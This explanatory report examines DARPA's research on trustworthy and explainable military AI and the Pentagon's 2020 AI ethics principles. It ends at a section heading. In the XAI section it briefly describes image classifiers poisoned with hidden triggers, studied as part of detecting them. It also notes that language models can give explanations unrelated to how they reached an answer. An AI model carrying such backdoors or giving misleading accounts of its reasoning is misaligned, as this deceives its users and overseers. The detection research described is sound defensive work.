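# DARPA's case for trustworthy military AI and the Pentagon's AI ethics policies

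## Why DARPA ties military AI to trust

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. Since 2016 it has argued that service members will use artificial intelligence well only if they have good reason to trust it, and it has funded research on explanation and assurance to give them that reason. The Pentagon, which includes DARPA, adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and governs autonomy in weapons through Directive 3000.09. The research and the policies share terms, chiefly "trustworthy," but they come from different offices with different jobs.

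The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense. Since September 2025 it has also used the name Department of War under an executive order, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025), which keeps the older name in force wherever a statute uses it. Congress had not put the new name into law as of late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*.

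### Who does what in the Pentagon

DARPA was founded in 1958, shortly after the Soviet launch of Sputnik surprised the United States. Its mission is still to prevent such surprises and to create some of its own. Program managers who serve limited terms define the programs, and outside researchers carry them out. DARPA does not field weapons or write policy; policy offices on the Secretary of Defense's staff write the rules.

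The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to move AI into operational use across the department and to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. In December 2021 the deputy secretary ordered a successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed the JAIC in 2022 and took the lead on AI policy and shared tools. The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, thought it signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected it to get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster.

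In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth made the research and engineering chief, who oversees both DARPA and the CDAO, the department's only chief technology officer. Hegseth's memo, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), is mostly about speed. It leaves fielding to the military services, whose program offices "own the last mile".

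This division of labor matters because DARPA's argument is about soldiers in the field, and DARPA hands off its work long before it reaches them. Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described the handoffs in a March 2024 public interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, titled *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*. DARPA gave the JAIC algorithms for detecting doctored images, so that the center could assess them and demonstrate them across the force. It gave the CDAO defenses against attacks that fool a machine's sensors. Other work reaches the military through companies, which turn it into products that the Pentagon buys. Even when a DARPA program produces grounds for trust, someone else has to establish them again for a particular system, unit and place.

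### Trust and what deserves it

In this field, trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves that reliance for a given task and setting. The two can easily differ, since a soldier may rely on a bad system or switch off a good one. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. One way to achieve this is explainability, a system's ability to give users reasons for its outputs that they can understand and use. Other ways include training, experience and test scores.

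A fuller account of trustworthiness comes from Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a report that the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses produced under a Pentagon contract. Tate sets three conditions:

- When people employ the system correctly, it dependably does well what they intend it to do.
- When people employ it correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable.
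- The people who are meant to work with it will, dependably, employ it correctly.

Engineers are most likely to miss the condition about people. A self-driving car that needs its driver to take over suddenly after hours of boredom fails this condition however good its software is, because people are very bad at monitoring a task they take no part in. Tate also cites software for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, it raised costs without raising detection rates, and some patients had worse outcomes. That evidence is from 2015 and earlier, so it is weak evidence about today's software, but it is a reason to be wary of any military trial in which the operators know they are being tested.

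A hypothetical example shows the value of calibration. Suppose a target recognizer, software that labels vehicles in camera images as hostile or not, is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in dust. Its operator, judging the same images alone, is right 70% of the time in either condition. The operator has to classify 200 vehicles, 100 in clear weather and 100 in dust.

| What the operator does (invented figures) | Right in clear weather | Right in dust | Right in total |
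|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the advice | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Always rejects it and judges alone | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Accepts in clear weather, judges alone in dust | 90 | 70 | 160 |

An operator who always accepts the recognizer's output loses ten correct calls in dust, and one who always rejects it loses twenty in clear weather. An operator who knows which condition holds and how it affects the recognizer avoids both losses, without any improvement in the software or the operator's eyesight.

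An average would hide this. Over the 200 vehicles, the recognizer is right 75% of the time and the operator 70%, so an operator who knew only those averages would accept all the recognizer's calls. If the unit moves somewhere dustier, where 160 of the 200 vehicles appear in dust, always accepting those calls yields 132 correct identifications and always rejecting them yields 140, so rejecting becomes the better fixed rule. An operator who decides whether to accept each call based on the condition gets 148 right.

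The operator doesn't need an explanation from the recognizer in this example, since a line about dust in the training manual would be enough. Explanation becomes more valuable when nobody has thought to test in dust, and the operator has to work out from the recognizer's explanation that it is reacting to haze and not to the vehicle. In the original case, even the calibrated operator gets 40 vehicles out of 200 wrong. Whoever authorizes the use has to decide whether that is good enough to fire on, and needs something other than the operator's ability to judge when to trust the recognizer.

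### Assurance

The authorizing official needs assurance, meaning evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will behave as required in a stated setting. Tate considers a system assured once the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to permit its use in specified contexts. Applying this standard means determining who must trust the system before its use is approved, how much confidence the risks and benefits require, and how much confidence the available evidence justifies.

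With the invented recognizer, the operator needs to know when to accept a label, while the commander needs to know how often operator and machine together will be wrong. Modest confidence may be enough if the recognizer only points a second camera, but much more is needed if it points a gun. If the 60% figure for dust came from 12 correct labels on 20 test images, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%. The testers could not yet tell whether the recognizer does worse in dust than the operator's 70%, and the operator's whole rule depends on that. With 120 right out of 200, the interval would narrow to roughly 53% to 67%, which is below 70% and gives the rule some support.

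Engineers in safety and cybersecurity set out such reasoning in an assurance case, a collection of explicit arguments, each backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. In Tate's view, the purpose of testing is to produce the evidence these arguments lack. An assurance case also distinguishes between audiences that the word "trust" lumps together. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicized that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That might comfort a nervous passenger, but it was irrelevant to a regulator.

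Tate objects to talk of "building in" trust because designers can make a system more trustworthy, but operators, commanders and the public each decide whether to rely on it, on different grounds and after the design is done. Tate compares machine learning to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. The Pentagon can then either field systems without knowing how trustworthy they are or limit itself to what the evidence supports.

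### The argument from trust to use

DARPA made its case in August 2016 in the call for proposals that opened its explainable AI program, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Pentagon faces challenges that demand more intelligent and more autonomous systems.
2. Machine learning makes such systems possible, but its best-performing methods are often the hardest to explain.
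3. People who depend on a system's decisions need to understand the reasons for them, or they cannot judge when to rely on the system and how to use it.
4. Therefore the effectiveness of these systems will be limited unless they can explain themselves, and explainable AI is essential if users are to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them.

The call gives two examples of such users. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm, many of them false alarms, and must decide which to investigate further. A test operator tries out a new autonomous system and must decide how to use it on future missions, some of which its designers never anticipated. DARPA's web page for the program, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, calls the users "future warfighters", the Pentagon's word for service members who use a system in operations.

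The word "appropriately" in DARPA's wording allows for an explanation that leads a user to trust the machine less, which would be the right result in the dust. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself*, a news report from that August, instead makes trust sound like something to increase. It summarized the agency's view as being that people won't make full use of AI until they trust it not to fail.

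The claim about opacity was fair in 2016. DARPA observed that early AI programs, which reasoned with symbols and rules, could print a trace of their steps but were expensive to build and broke down in the real world. The methods that replaced them worked better, but their results were harder to explain. DARPA described a trade-off between performance and explainability, with deep learning at one end and simple decision trees at the other, and wanted to give developers a range of choices along it.

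The claim that people must understand a system's reasons to rely on it is more doubtful. People sensibly rely on many things they couldn't explain, given a track record and some idea of its limits. Tate treats explanation as an incomplete form of assurance, useful only where it improves people's reliance on the system or strengthens an assurance claim. Operators and regulators will usually need different explanations. Some of what Turek reported in 2024 also supports this doubt. Work on the explainable AI program had shown that first impressions last. Users whose early dealings with a system went well tended to over-trust it, and those who started badly tended to under-trust it. Turek suggested planning a sequence of early encounters with the system, which is closer to training than to explanation.

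A system's explanation may also be false. Gregory Allen, who was interviewing Turek, pointed out that a large language model will readily explain an answer, but that the explanation often bears no resemblance to the process that produced it. Such an explanation could raise a user's trust without making the system more trustworthy. Turek replied that people also make up their reasons after the fact. That is true, but armies train, test and supervise soldiers rather than relying on their accounts of themselves.

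DARPA's argument is strongest for the test operator. Nobody can test a system under every condition, and when a mission goes beyond the tested conditions, the operator can't rely on the test record. The system's reasons for its decisions might help, and DARPA designed its program to measure whether they do in practice.

### Betting lives on it

By 2024 the emphasis had moved from whether users trusted a system to whether it deserved their trust. Turek said the Information Innovation Office aimed for "AI that we can bet our lives on", and added that doing so should not be foolish. The addition matters because people can bet their lives on a machine that is not trustworthy.

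Turek argued that the military cannot simply wait for industry to build trustworthy AI, partly because companies look for quick business opportunities and can pick the uses that suit the technology. The military may have less choice, because adversaries may press it into using AI where it would rather not. The stakes also differ. Turek did not think industry had, in many cases, moved beyond tools such as document summarizers to ones that make life-or-death decisions, or even life-or-death recommendations for a human to approve. *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* (2024), the Department of Defense's news story about the event, presented such recommendations as a particular goal of DARPA's work. In the interview, they came up as an example of what commercial AI was not ready for.

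Pressure from adversaries is a good reason to fund research on trustworthy AI early, but that is also when a commander would be most tempted to field a system before there is enough evidence that it can be trusted.

On March 27, 2024, Turek also estimated that "probably something like 70 percent" of DARPA's programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form. That figure is a share of programs, not of funding, and it includes programs that don't study trust.

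### What the argument leaves open

DARPA has not settled what "trustworthy" means. A funding call from Turek's office, listed by NJIT as *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide*, names "defining and creating trustworthy AI systems" as the main research challenge on the way to proficient AI. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* comes closest to a definition, describing technology that operates reliably, interacts appropriately with people, and meets national security and societal needs "in an ethical manner". The first two criteria correspond fairly well to Tate's conditions, but no step in the 2016 argument leads to the third.

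That argument makes trust a condition of effective use, but effective use can still be wrong. Even if the invented recognizer had a perfect record in all weathers and its operator knew exactly when to rely on it, a commander could still use both in an unlawful attack. That attack would meet the 2016 argument's standard for effective use. Someone who objects on principle to letting software pick out human targets also has no reason to drop the objection when the error rate falls.

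In Tate's account, the requirements for an assurance case can include the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Testers can then look for evidence that the system and its users will comply with them. But someone must first decide what the requirements are and which uses to rule out no matter how well the system performs. The Pentagon addresses these questions through its five AI ethics principles of 2020 and, for weapons, Directive 3000.09.

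## How DARPA's programs test explanation and assurance

DARPA first tested its argument about trust through the Explainable AI program (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021. In later programs, researchers studied how far pilots and medics would rely on a machine. In the newest programs, researchers seek evidence about the machine itself, using logical proof and ethical benchmarks for autonomous weapons.

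### What 12,700 people did with explanations

In May 2017, eleven teams began building systems that could explain themselves, and a twelfth began studying the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide briefing from the end of the program, groups the techniques under three strategies:

- Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow directly, such as a decision tree or a causal model.
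- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognize, or produces reasons along with its answers.
- Model induction leaves the original model alone. It tries out many inputs, records the outputs and fits a simpler model that roughly reproduces them.

An interpretable model's explanation is the procedure the model follows. An induced model only approximates another model, so it can mislead the user about the original.

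Some of the program's results contradicted DARPA's expectation that making models more explainable would make them less accurate. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used algorithms designed for explanation to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training. Where it wasn't, they could correct its first answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are modest, and they didn't require anyone to read an explanation. They show that explanation methods can make a model more accurate, but not that the most accurate models are now as easy to understand as a decision tree.

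The program's main evidence about people comes from user studies with about 12,700 participants. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video. The other 10,800 (85%) worked alone, many of them on online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay.

Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that didn't. That is weak support for DARPA's argument, since people may like an explanation that doesn't improve their judgment. The findings on performance are more useful. Explanations improved people's work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. They were most valuable when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases, which were the situations most important to DARPA's 2016 argument. But the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse, which is a concern for soldiers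 under fire, who have little attention to spare.

Explanations worked well for users who had time and expertise. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a tool to help radiologists detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. It explained each classification with past examples chosen to teach the user why the algorithm had made that decision. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had evidently learned how the software behaved, but not necessarily how to tell whether its answers were right.

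Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied classifiers that an attacker had "poisoned" so that a hidden trigger, such as a colored patch, would make them misclassify an image. People using an XAI tool to search for triggers outperformed the automated detectors available in September 2020. Other researchers in the program borrowed the after-action review, the military's routine for reviewing a completed mission. Participants who followed this routine found more of an AI's reasoning flaws, with greater precision, than participants who didn't.

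In the Berkeley team's work on self-driving cars, letting users give the system advice as written rules raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone. The advice also made the car safer by supplying knowledge about the world that the learning algorithm had missed, so in this case trust and trustworthiness rose together.

The program's design limits what anyone can conclude from its results. DARPA had planned to run the techniques on common problems, but let the teams choose from a wide range of tasks instead. The evaluators then built a system to score how well each team had designed its user study. This probably improved the studies, but it did not let DARPA rank the techniques. The psychology team was also supposed to produce a computational model of explanation, but produced only descriptive ones. DARPA therefore had many examples of explanations that helped, but no reliable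 way to predict which explanation would help a given soldier.

### More confidence and worse decisions

Later experiments add evidence that people can trust a system more without judging better. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study in which people matched scientific papers to suitable reviewers while popular explanation methods highlighted passages that might be relevant. The highlights made participants more confident, but their decisions got worse. As in much of XAI, the participants and task were substitutes for real users and real work, so the result suggests a risk for expert users but doesn't establish how explanations affect them.

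*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that explanation interfaces increased users' trust in the system and their sense that they understood it, which partly accounted for greater over-reliance. Users who trusted the AI more agreed with it more often. They were better at accepting its advice when it was right and they were wrong, but worse at keeping their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. Participants who objectively understood which features mattered to the model performed better, but feeling that they understood the system did not have the same effect.

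Much of the research can't show whether trust has become "appropriate", the word DARPA used in 2016, or has only increased. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reviewed 90 studies, of which 60 measured trust with surveys and questionnaires and 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. A questionnaire can show that trust has gone up, but to find out whether it is appropriate, researchers have to compare people's choices with the right answers, including in cases where the machine fails.

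### A pilot in the seat

According to DARPA's *ACE*, the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program set out to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" in combat autonomy, with dogfighting as the test problem. Calibrating trust includes lowering it when a pilot trusts the system too much.

In the program's first phase, the contractor SoarTech developed an experimental method for modeling and measuring pilots' trust in dogfighting software and tested a display that showed pilots how trustworthy the AI was, as Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reported. Such a display could be very useful if its reading dropped before the software failed, but if it lagged, it would encourage pilots to rely on the software while it was failing. SoarTech addressed the right problem, though no public results seem to show whether pilots' trust in the air came to match the software's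 performance.

In 2023, AI algorithms controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA calls this the first such test in the air. The tests continued in 2024. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI. They never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

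That is an impressive engineering result, because the software flew a real fighter close to another aircraft, but it is thin evidence of reliability. Even if all 21 flights were independent trials of the same software in similar conditions, zero takeovers would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with pilots having to take over on up to about 13% of flights. Outsiders also don't know how well the AI fought. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials declined, on national security grounds, to release its win-loss record.

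The flights also couldn't show that the pilots' trust was calibrated. A pilot with calibrated trust takes over when the software is about to fail and leaves it alone otherwise. When no takeover is needed, a pilot with sound judgment and a complacent one behave the same way. To tell them apart, experimenters would have to make the software fail sometimes, which is a good reason to do this work in a simulator.

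### Medics who disagree

DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) program studies trust in algorithms that make decisions on which experts may disagree, such as whom a medic should treat first when there isn't time to treat everyone. These decisions may have no correct answer against which to score an algorithm. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. The program's hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to an algorithm that decides as they would.

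To test this, researchers first need a measure of how someone decides. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) shows how to build one for triage. Each scenario offers several choices, each labeled high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion. A person's choices across many scenarios form a profile. Researchers can then steer a language model toward that profile and score its alignment by how closely its choices match the person's.

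The fullest results come from the program's evaluation team, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They used four attributes:

- how much someone favors patients who are not to blame for the situation;
- how much someone favors patients from their own unit;
- how much weight someone gives to their own safety;
- whether someone searches for more casualties or stays with the current ones.

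The steered models matched their targets significantly better than an unsteered baseline on all four. The team recruited 75 service members, mostly combat medics, and reported results for 64. Each participant saw decisions from an aligned AI, a baseline AI and a misaligned AI, and rated how much they trusted each one. Alignment predicted trust only weakly, with correlations of .22 and .23, each accounting for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. But when participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time.

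These two results are compatible because the forced choice shows only which machine people prefer when they must delegate to one of them, not whether they would rather delegate than decide for themselves. The second question is closer to what a commander needs to know. The program's newest journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), has the positive finding in its title, but the small correlations suggest that trust depends mostly on factors other than alignment.

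British trials in October 2025 used ITM's methods with military medics, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defense science laboratory (Dstl), explains that participants reviewed a "medic's" decisions and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. This keeps opinions about AI from obscuring the effect of alignment, but it also means that the trial measured trust in a like-minded colleague, and medics who know that the colleague is software may answer differently.

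A deeper problem with using alignment as grounds for trust is that people can have priorities they ought not to act on. A medic who favors casualties from their own unit may well trust an AI that does the same, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to set the order of treatment. The British scenarios partly avoid this conflict by making the injuries comparable, so that urgency doesn't settle the order. When urgency does settle it, a high alignment score could mean that the machine has copied the medic's bias. Someone else still has to decide which priorities a machine may have, because ITM measures only whether a person sees their own priorities in it.

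DARPA has since moved the program beyond medicine. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, by Kitware, a company that builds the algorithms, describes triage as the first phase's domain, and the second phase turns to cybersecurity. DARPA's *In the Moment* now states a wider aim of developing a theory that predicts delegation across domains. It also calls AI "super intelligence", though the research is the same.

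### The charge that DARPA studies machines more than people

Critics have argued that military researchers neglect the human side of trust in AI. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined the US military's approach to human-machine teams. CSET found the word "trust" in only 18 of the 789 research components related to autonomy, and 11 of the 287 related to AI, in the military's 2020 science and technology programs. Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* (2020) gives the same figures. CSET's *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams* argues that developers prefer to "build trust into the system" by making AI more transparent, explainable and reliable, instead of studying trust directly.

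The count is a crude measure. It covers the whole military, gives small and large projects the same weight, and misses work on reliance that uses other words. It is also partly unfair to DARPA. XAI ran experiments on thousands of people, ACE paid a contractor to measure pilots' trust, and ITM, which came after the CSET study, set out to explain willingness to delegate.

The criticism is stronger when applied to which people DARPA studied and what they were doing. Most XAI participants worked alone, many of them online, and probably few had training or stakes comparable to a soldier's. One ITM-related pilot study, by Shortland, Cohn and colleagues, deliberately used 263 civilians with no triage experience to see how trust forms without expertise. That is a sensible laboratory question, but it leaves open how a medic's trust develops over months with the same system and unit. ACE had the right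 users in a real aircraft, but its public results are about the aircraft rather than the users. The study by McVay and colleagues comes closest to what CSET wanted. It presented military medics with realistic choices and measured their decisions to delegate, in a sample of 64.

### Scoring the ethics of a weapon

Contractors in the ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) program build benchmarks for autonomous weapons. The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a system is to handle it. The program does not use soldiers as test subjects, and it does not develop weapons or the algorithms that run them.

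DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), starts from the Pentagon's five principles, that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Contractors break each principle into attributes, then behaviors, then things a tester can observe. For a decision to fire, these might include whether the system checked the no-strike list, how much collateral damage it estimated, whether the force was proportionate and whether the system could still break off the attack. The contractors then define readiness levels for each principle, modeled on the scale engineers use to grade a technology's maturity. A weapon might be rated level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable".

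They generate simulated scenes and make them harder by moving civilians closer to the target, degrading communications, changing the rules of engagement or having the enemy use deception. In the second phase, the scenarios can include orders that create dilemmas under the laws of war. This is an advance on XAI, whose argument did not address lawfulness.

Testers need to see both a system's decision and the steps that led to it. DARPA therefore wants "test ports" that expose the intermediate reasoning, and accepts only algorithms whose inner workings testers can inspect. These explanations are for evaluators, who have more time than operators to use them.

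DARPA set targets for the benchmarks themselves:

| Measure | What it captures | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios and algorithms that the benchmark can score | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials, with slightly varied conditions, that return the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far testers can cut the number of inputs and keep 90% of phase 1 coverage | None | Not yet set |

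In DARPA's own example, a benchmark that scores 800 of 1,000 scenarios has 80% coverage. If 30 of 50 near-identical scenarios get the same score, repeatability is 60%. Both are reasonable requirements for a measuring instrument, but they do little to show whether it measures ethics. By the arithmetic of those examples, a benchmark that gave every scenario the same level would get 100% on both, because it would never produce an error or change its score. DARPA's definition of repeatability rules this out by requiring the "correct" level, but someone has to decide which level is correct. The numbers depend on the judgment of an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications, which reviews the work, and a government team, which judges whether the coverage is acceptable.

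How to break down the principles is also unsettled. DARPA's table of examples lists the ability to shut down a misbehaving system under "reliable", but the Pentagon's principles list it under "governable". The table's examples for "equitable" and "traceable" concern what developers did while building the system, which a simulated battle can't reveal.

DARPA also wants to measure how a weapon reasons about hard ethical cases separately from how well it recognizes objects, which helps testers find the source of a failure. But a weapon that reasons well may still kill a family if it mistakes their vehicle for a tank, so testers can conclude little from a high ethical score without also knowing the recognition score.

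Someone also has to weigh the values against each other. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), which addresses a similar problem, proposes a way to derive the weights automatically. It describes how an autonomous system could run many simulated scenarios with different levels of force protection and proportionality, work out the weights and then decide whether to fire. Most people would want a commander to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable to protect one's own troops.

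DARPA gave ASIMOV contracts to seven organizations, including Lockheed Martin, Kitware and the University of New South Wales. In the announcement by DARPA (2024), program manager T. J. Klausutis said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". *REBAR* (2026), the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, appeared in May 2026 with DARPA funding, and its name uses ASIMOV's vocabulary. The program's two phases were to last 24 months, so contracts that began in December 2024 would run to about the end of 2026. DARPA's *ASIMOV* still describes the benchmarks as a goal, and DARPA does not appear to have announced final results or a decision to close the program.

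### Proof as assurance

CLARA, or Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, is DARPA's 2026 attempt to get assurance from the way a system is built. It combines machine learning, which finds patterns in data, with automated reasoning, which applies explicit rules and can show every step of a deduction. Companies often attach a reasoning component to a large language model, but DARPA's *CLARA* says this typically gives weak assurance because the system still relies mostly on the learned part. CLARA's researchers are to integrate the two methods much more tightly. In a way, this revives the early rule-based programs and tries to add the flexibility they lacked.

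Granted's *DARPA Launches CLARA Program for High-Assurance AI Systems* (2026) quotes the program's definition of assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logic. A favorable test record would not be enough, because people must be able to check why the system reached a conclusion. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, DARPA expects open-source software that can handle large problems and adapt to new data.

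*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), the program manager's briefing, describes the program as an exploratory effort to create new foundations. DARPA (2026) set a target of June 16 for awards and June 22 for the start, so the program's design can be judged, but there are few results so far.

A proof about a weapon's software can't guarantee safe behavior if its premises are false. Suppose a weapon must never fire when an ambulance is within 50 meters of the target. A reasoning system could prove that the software obeys this rule whenever its learned recognizer has registered the ambulance. But if the recognizer misses ambulances in dust, the weapon can fire on one even though the software behaves as proven. CLARA's tighter combination of learning and reasoning might help by putting what the recognizer has learned into a form a tester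 can read, which could reveal that it relies on the red cross rather than the vehicle. The tester would still have to collect pictures of ambulances in dust to find out how often the recognizer misses them.

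## The 2020 ethical principles and the offices that applied them

On February 21, 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which apply to both combat and office work. The Defense Innovation Board, an outside panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, had recommended them in October 2019 after a year of interviews, public listening sessions and exercises with Pentagon staff. The board gave its reasons in a long supporting document, *AI Principles*.

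The department reworded all five principles before adopting them. The table paraphrases the adopted text, as given in the JAIC's *A Closer Look*, and lists the main changes.

| Principle | What the adopted text requires | Main changes from the board's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Adds "care"; drops responsibility for "outcomes"; "human beings" becomes "DoD personnel" |
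| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | "Avoid" becomes "minimize"; drops the mention of harm to persons |
| Traceable | Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | "Technical experts" becomes "relevant personnel" |
| Reliable | Each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests and assures its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life | "Robustness" becomes "effectiveness"; "domain of use" becomes "uses" |
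| Governable | Systems do their intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences; the department can disengage or deactivate those that misbehave | "Harm or disruption" becomes "consequences"; drops "human or automated" and "escalatory" |

The department also changed the board's "should" to "will", which turned advice into commitments. Some of those commitments are narrower than the advice.

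### What the rewording changed

The loss of "outcomes" matters most when people follow procedure and the result is still terrible, as when a commander uses an approved system as trained and it hits a bus full of civilians. The board's draft would keep people responsible for that result, while the adopted text makes them responsible for the decision to use the system, which someone could argue was sound. The legal difference is probably small, since military justice and the laws of war apply either way. The board also had a demanding view of what makes a commander responsible, comparing the decision to use an AI system to consent, which has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. A commander who could not have known how the system would fail was not fully informed, which might be a reason to avoid promising responsibility for every outcome. The department does not appear to have explained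 the change.

The board chose "equitable" over "fair" because the Pentagon does not want its fights to be fair. It expected the principle to matter mostly outside combat, for instance if software trained on skewed records helped choose whom to promote. It cited Idaho as a warning, where a judge ruled in 2016 against an automated formula for disability benefits that used flawed data. The board did want targeting systems to be biased toward enemy combatants and away from civilians. In a footnote, it called continual emphasis on complete objectivity "misleading", because every system reflects its designers' choices of data and measures.

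For the "governable" principle, the board considered requiring that the Pentagon be able to disable every AI system completely, but decided against it. The military already uses weapons without AI that nobody can recall after a certain point, and a stricter rule for AI could constrain the military. The board also worried that AI systems on opposing sides might escalate a crisis faster than diplomats could calm it, so it suggested limits like the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. The adopted text covers escalation only as one kind of "unintended behavior".

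### Traceable and explainable

A system can be traceable without being able to explain its outputs, since none of the board's suggestions for this principle requires explanations. The suggestions were mostly about records: datasheets describing how people collected and labeled the training data, logs of who used a system and for what purpose, and reviews after a mission. The board also suggested automatically probing a system with hypothetical cases to check for bias and brittleness.

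The board discussed explainable AI, including DARPA's program on it, under the "reliable" principle. It described explanation as a possible way to verify systems and as critical to trust "at least in the near term". It said that how much explanation or assurance a system needs should depend on the mission, with more needed where lives are at stake.

The department changed "technical experts" to "relevant personnel", which extended the principle to operators and commanders. The meaning of "appropriate understanding" therefore varies with the job. An engineer may need to know where the training images came from, while the operator of the hypothetical target recognizer may need only the line about dust in the training manual. This standard is reasonable given the mixed results of DARPA's explanation research. But a large neural network with perfect records could satisfy the principle even if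 nobody, including its engineers, could explain why it classified a particular truck as hostile.

### From the JAIC to the toolkit

The Pentagon put the JAIC in charge of coordinating the work. Its director, Jack Shanahan, presented the principles as a source of advantage as well as an expression of American values. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Shanahan predicted that whichever country put such principles into practice would stay ahead in AI for years.

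On May 26, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued detailed orders in a memo (Department of Defense, 2021). She reaffirmed the principles, kept the JAIC as coordinator and set six tenets, covering governance, warfighter trust, the product lifecycle, the requirements for new systems, cooperation with outsiders, and the workforce. To earn warfighters' trust, the department would train them and test its systems, with real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users. The list does not include explanation, which was central to DARPA's 2016 argument. The stated goal was "trusted and trustworthy" AI, which treats trust and trustworthiness as separate ideas.

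Hicks gave a new working council 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish a strategy. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* is dated June 2022, about eight months later. It set out 64 lines of effort across the department. By then the CDAO was replacing the JAIC, and the CDAO's responsible AI division built the strategy's main product, the Responsible AI Toolkit. The office released it on November 14, 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023).

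The toolkit is a structured set of questions, worksheets and software for project teams. The CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes it as a first working version with more than 70 tools, mostly open-source ones from industry. The toolkit specifies who on a project is best placed to answer each question, so that a program manager doesn't have to track down experts. The CDAO argued that responsible AI lets warfighters trust the technology and so brings more of it to the battlefield, rejecting the common objection that it gets in their way. DARPA had made a similar argument in 2016.

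### How "governable" becomes a check on a project

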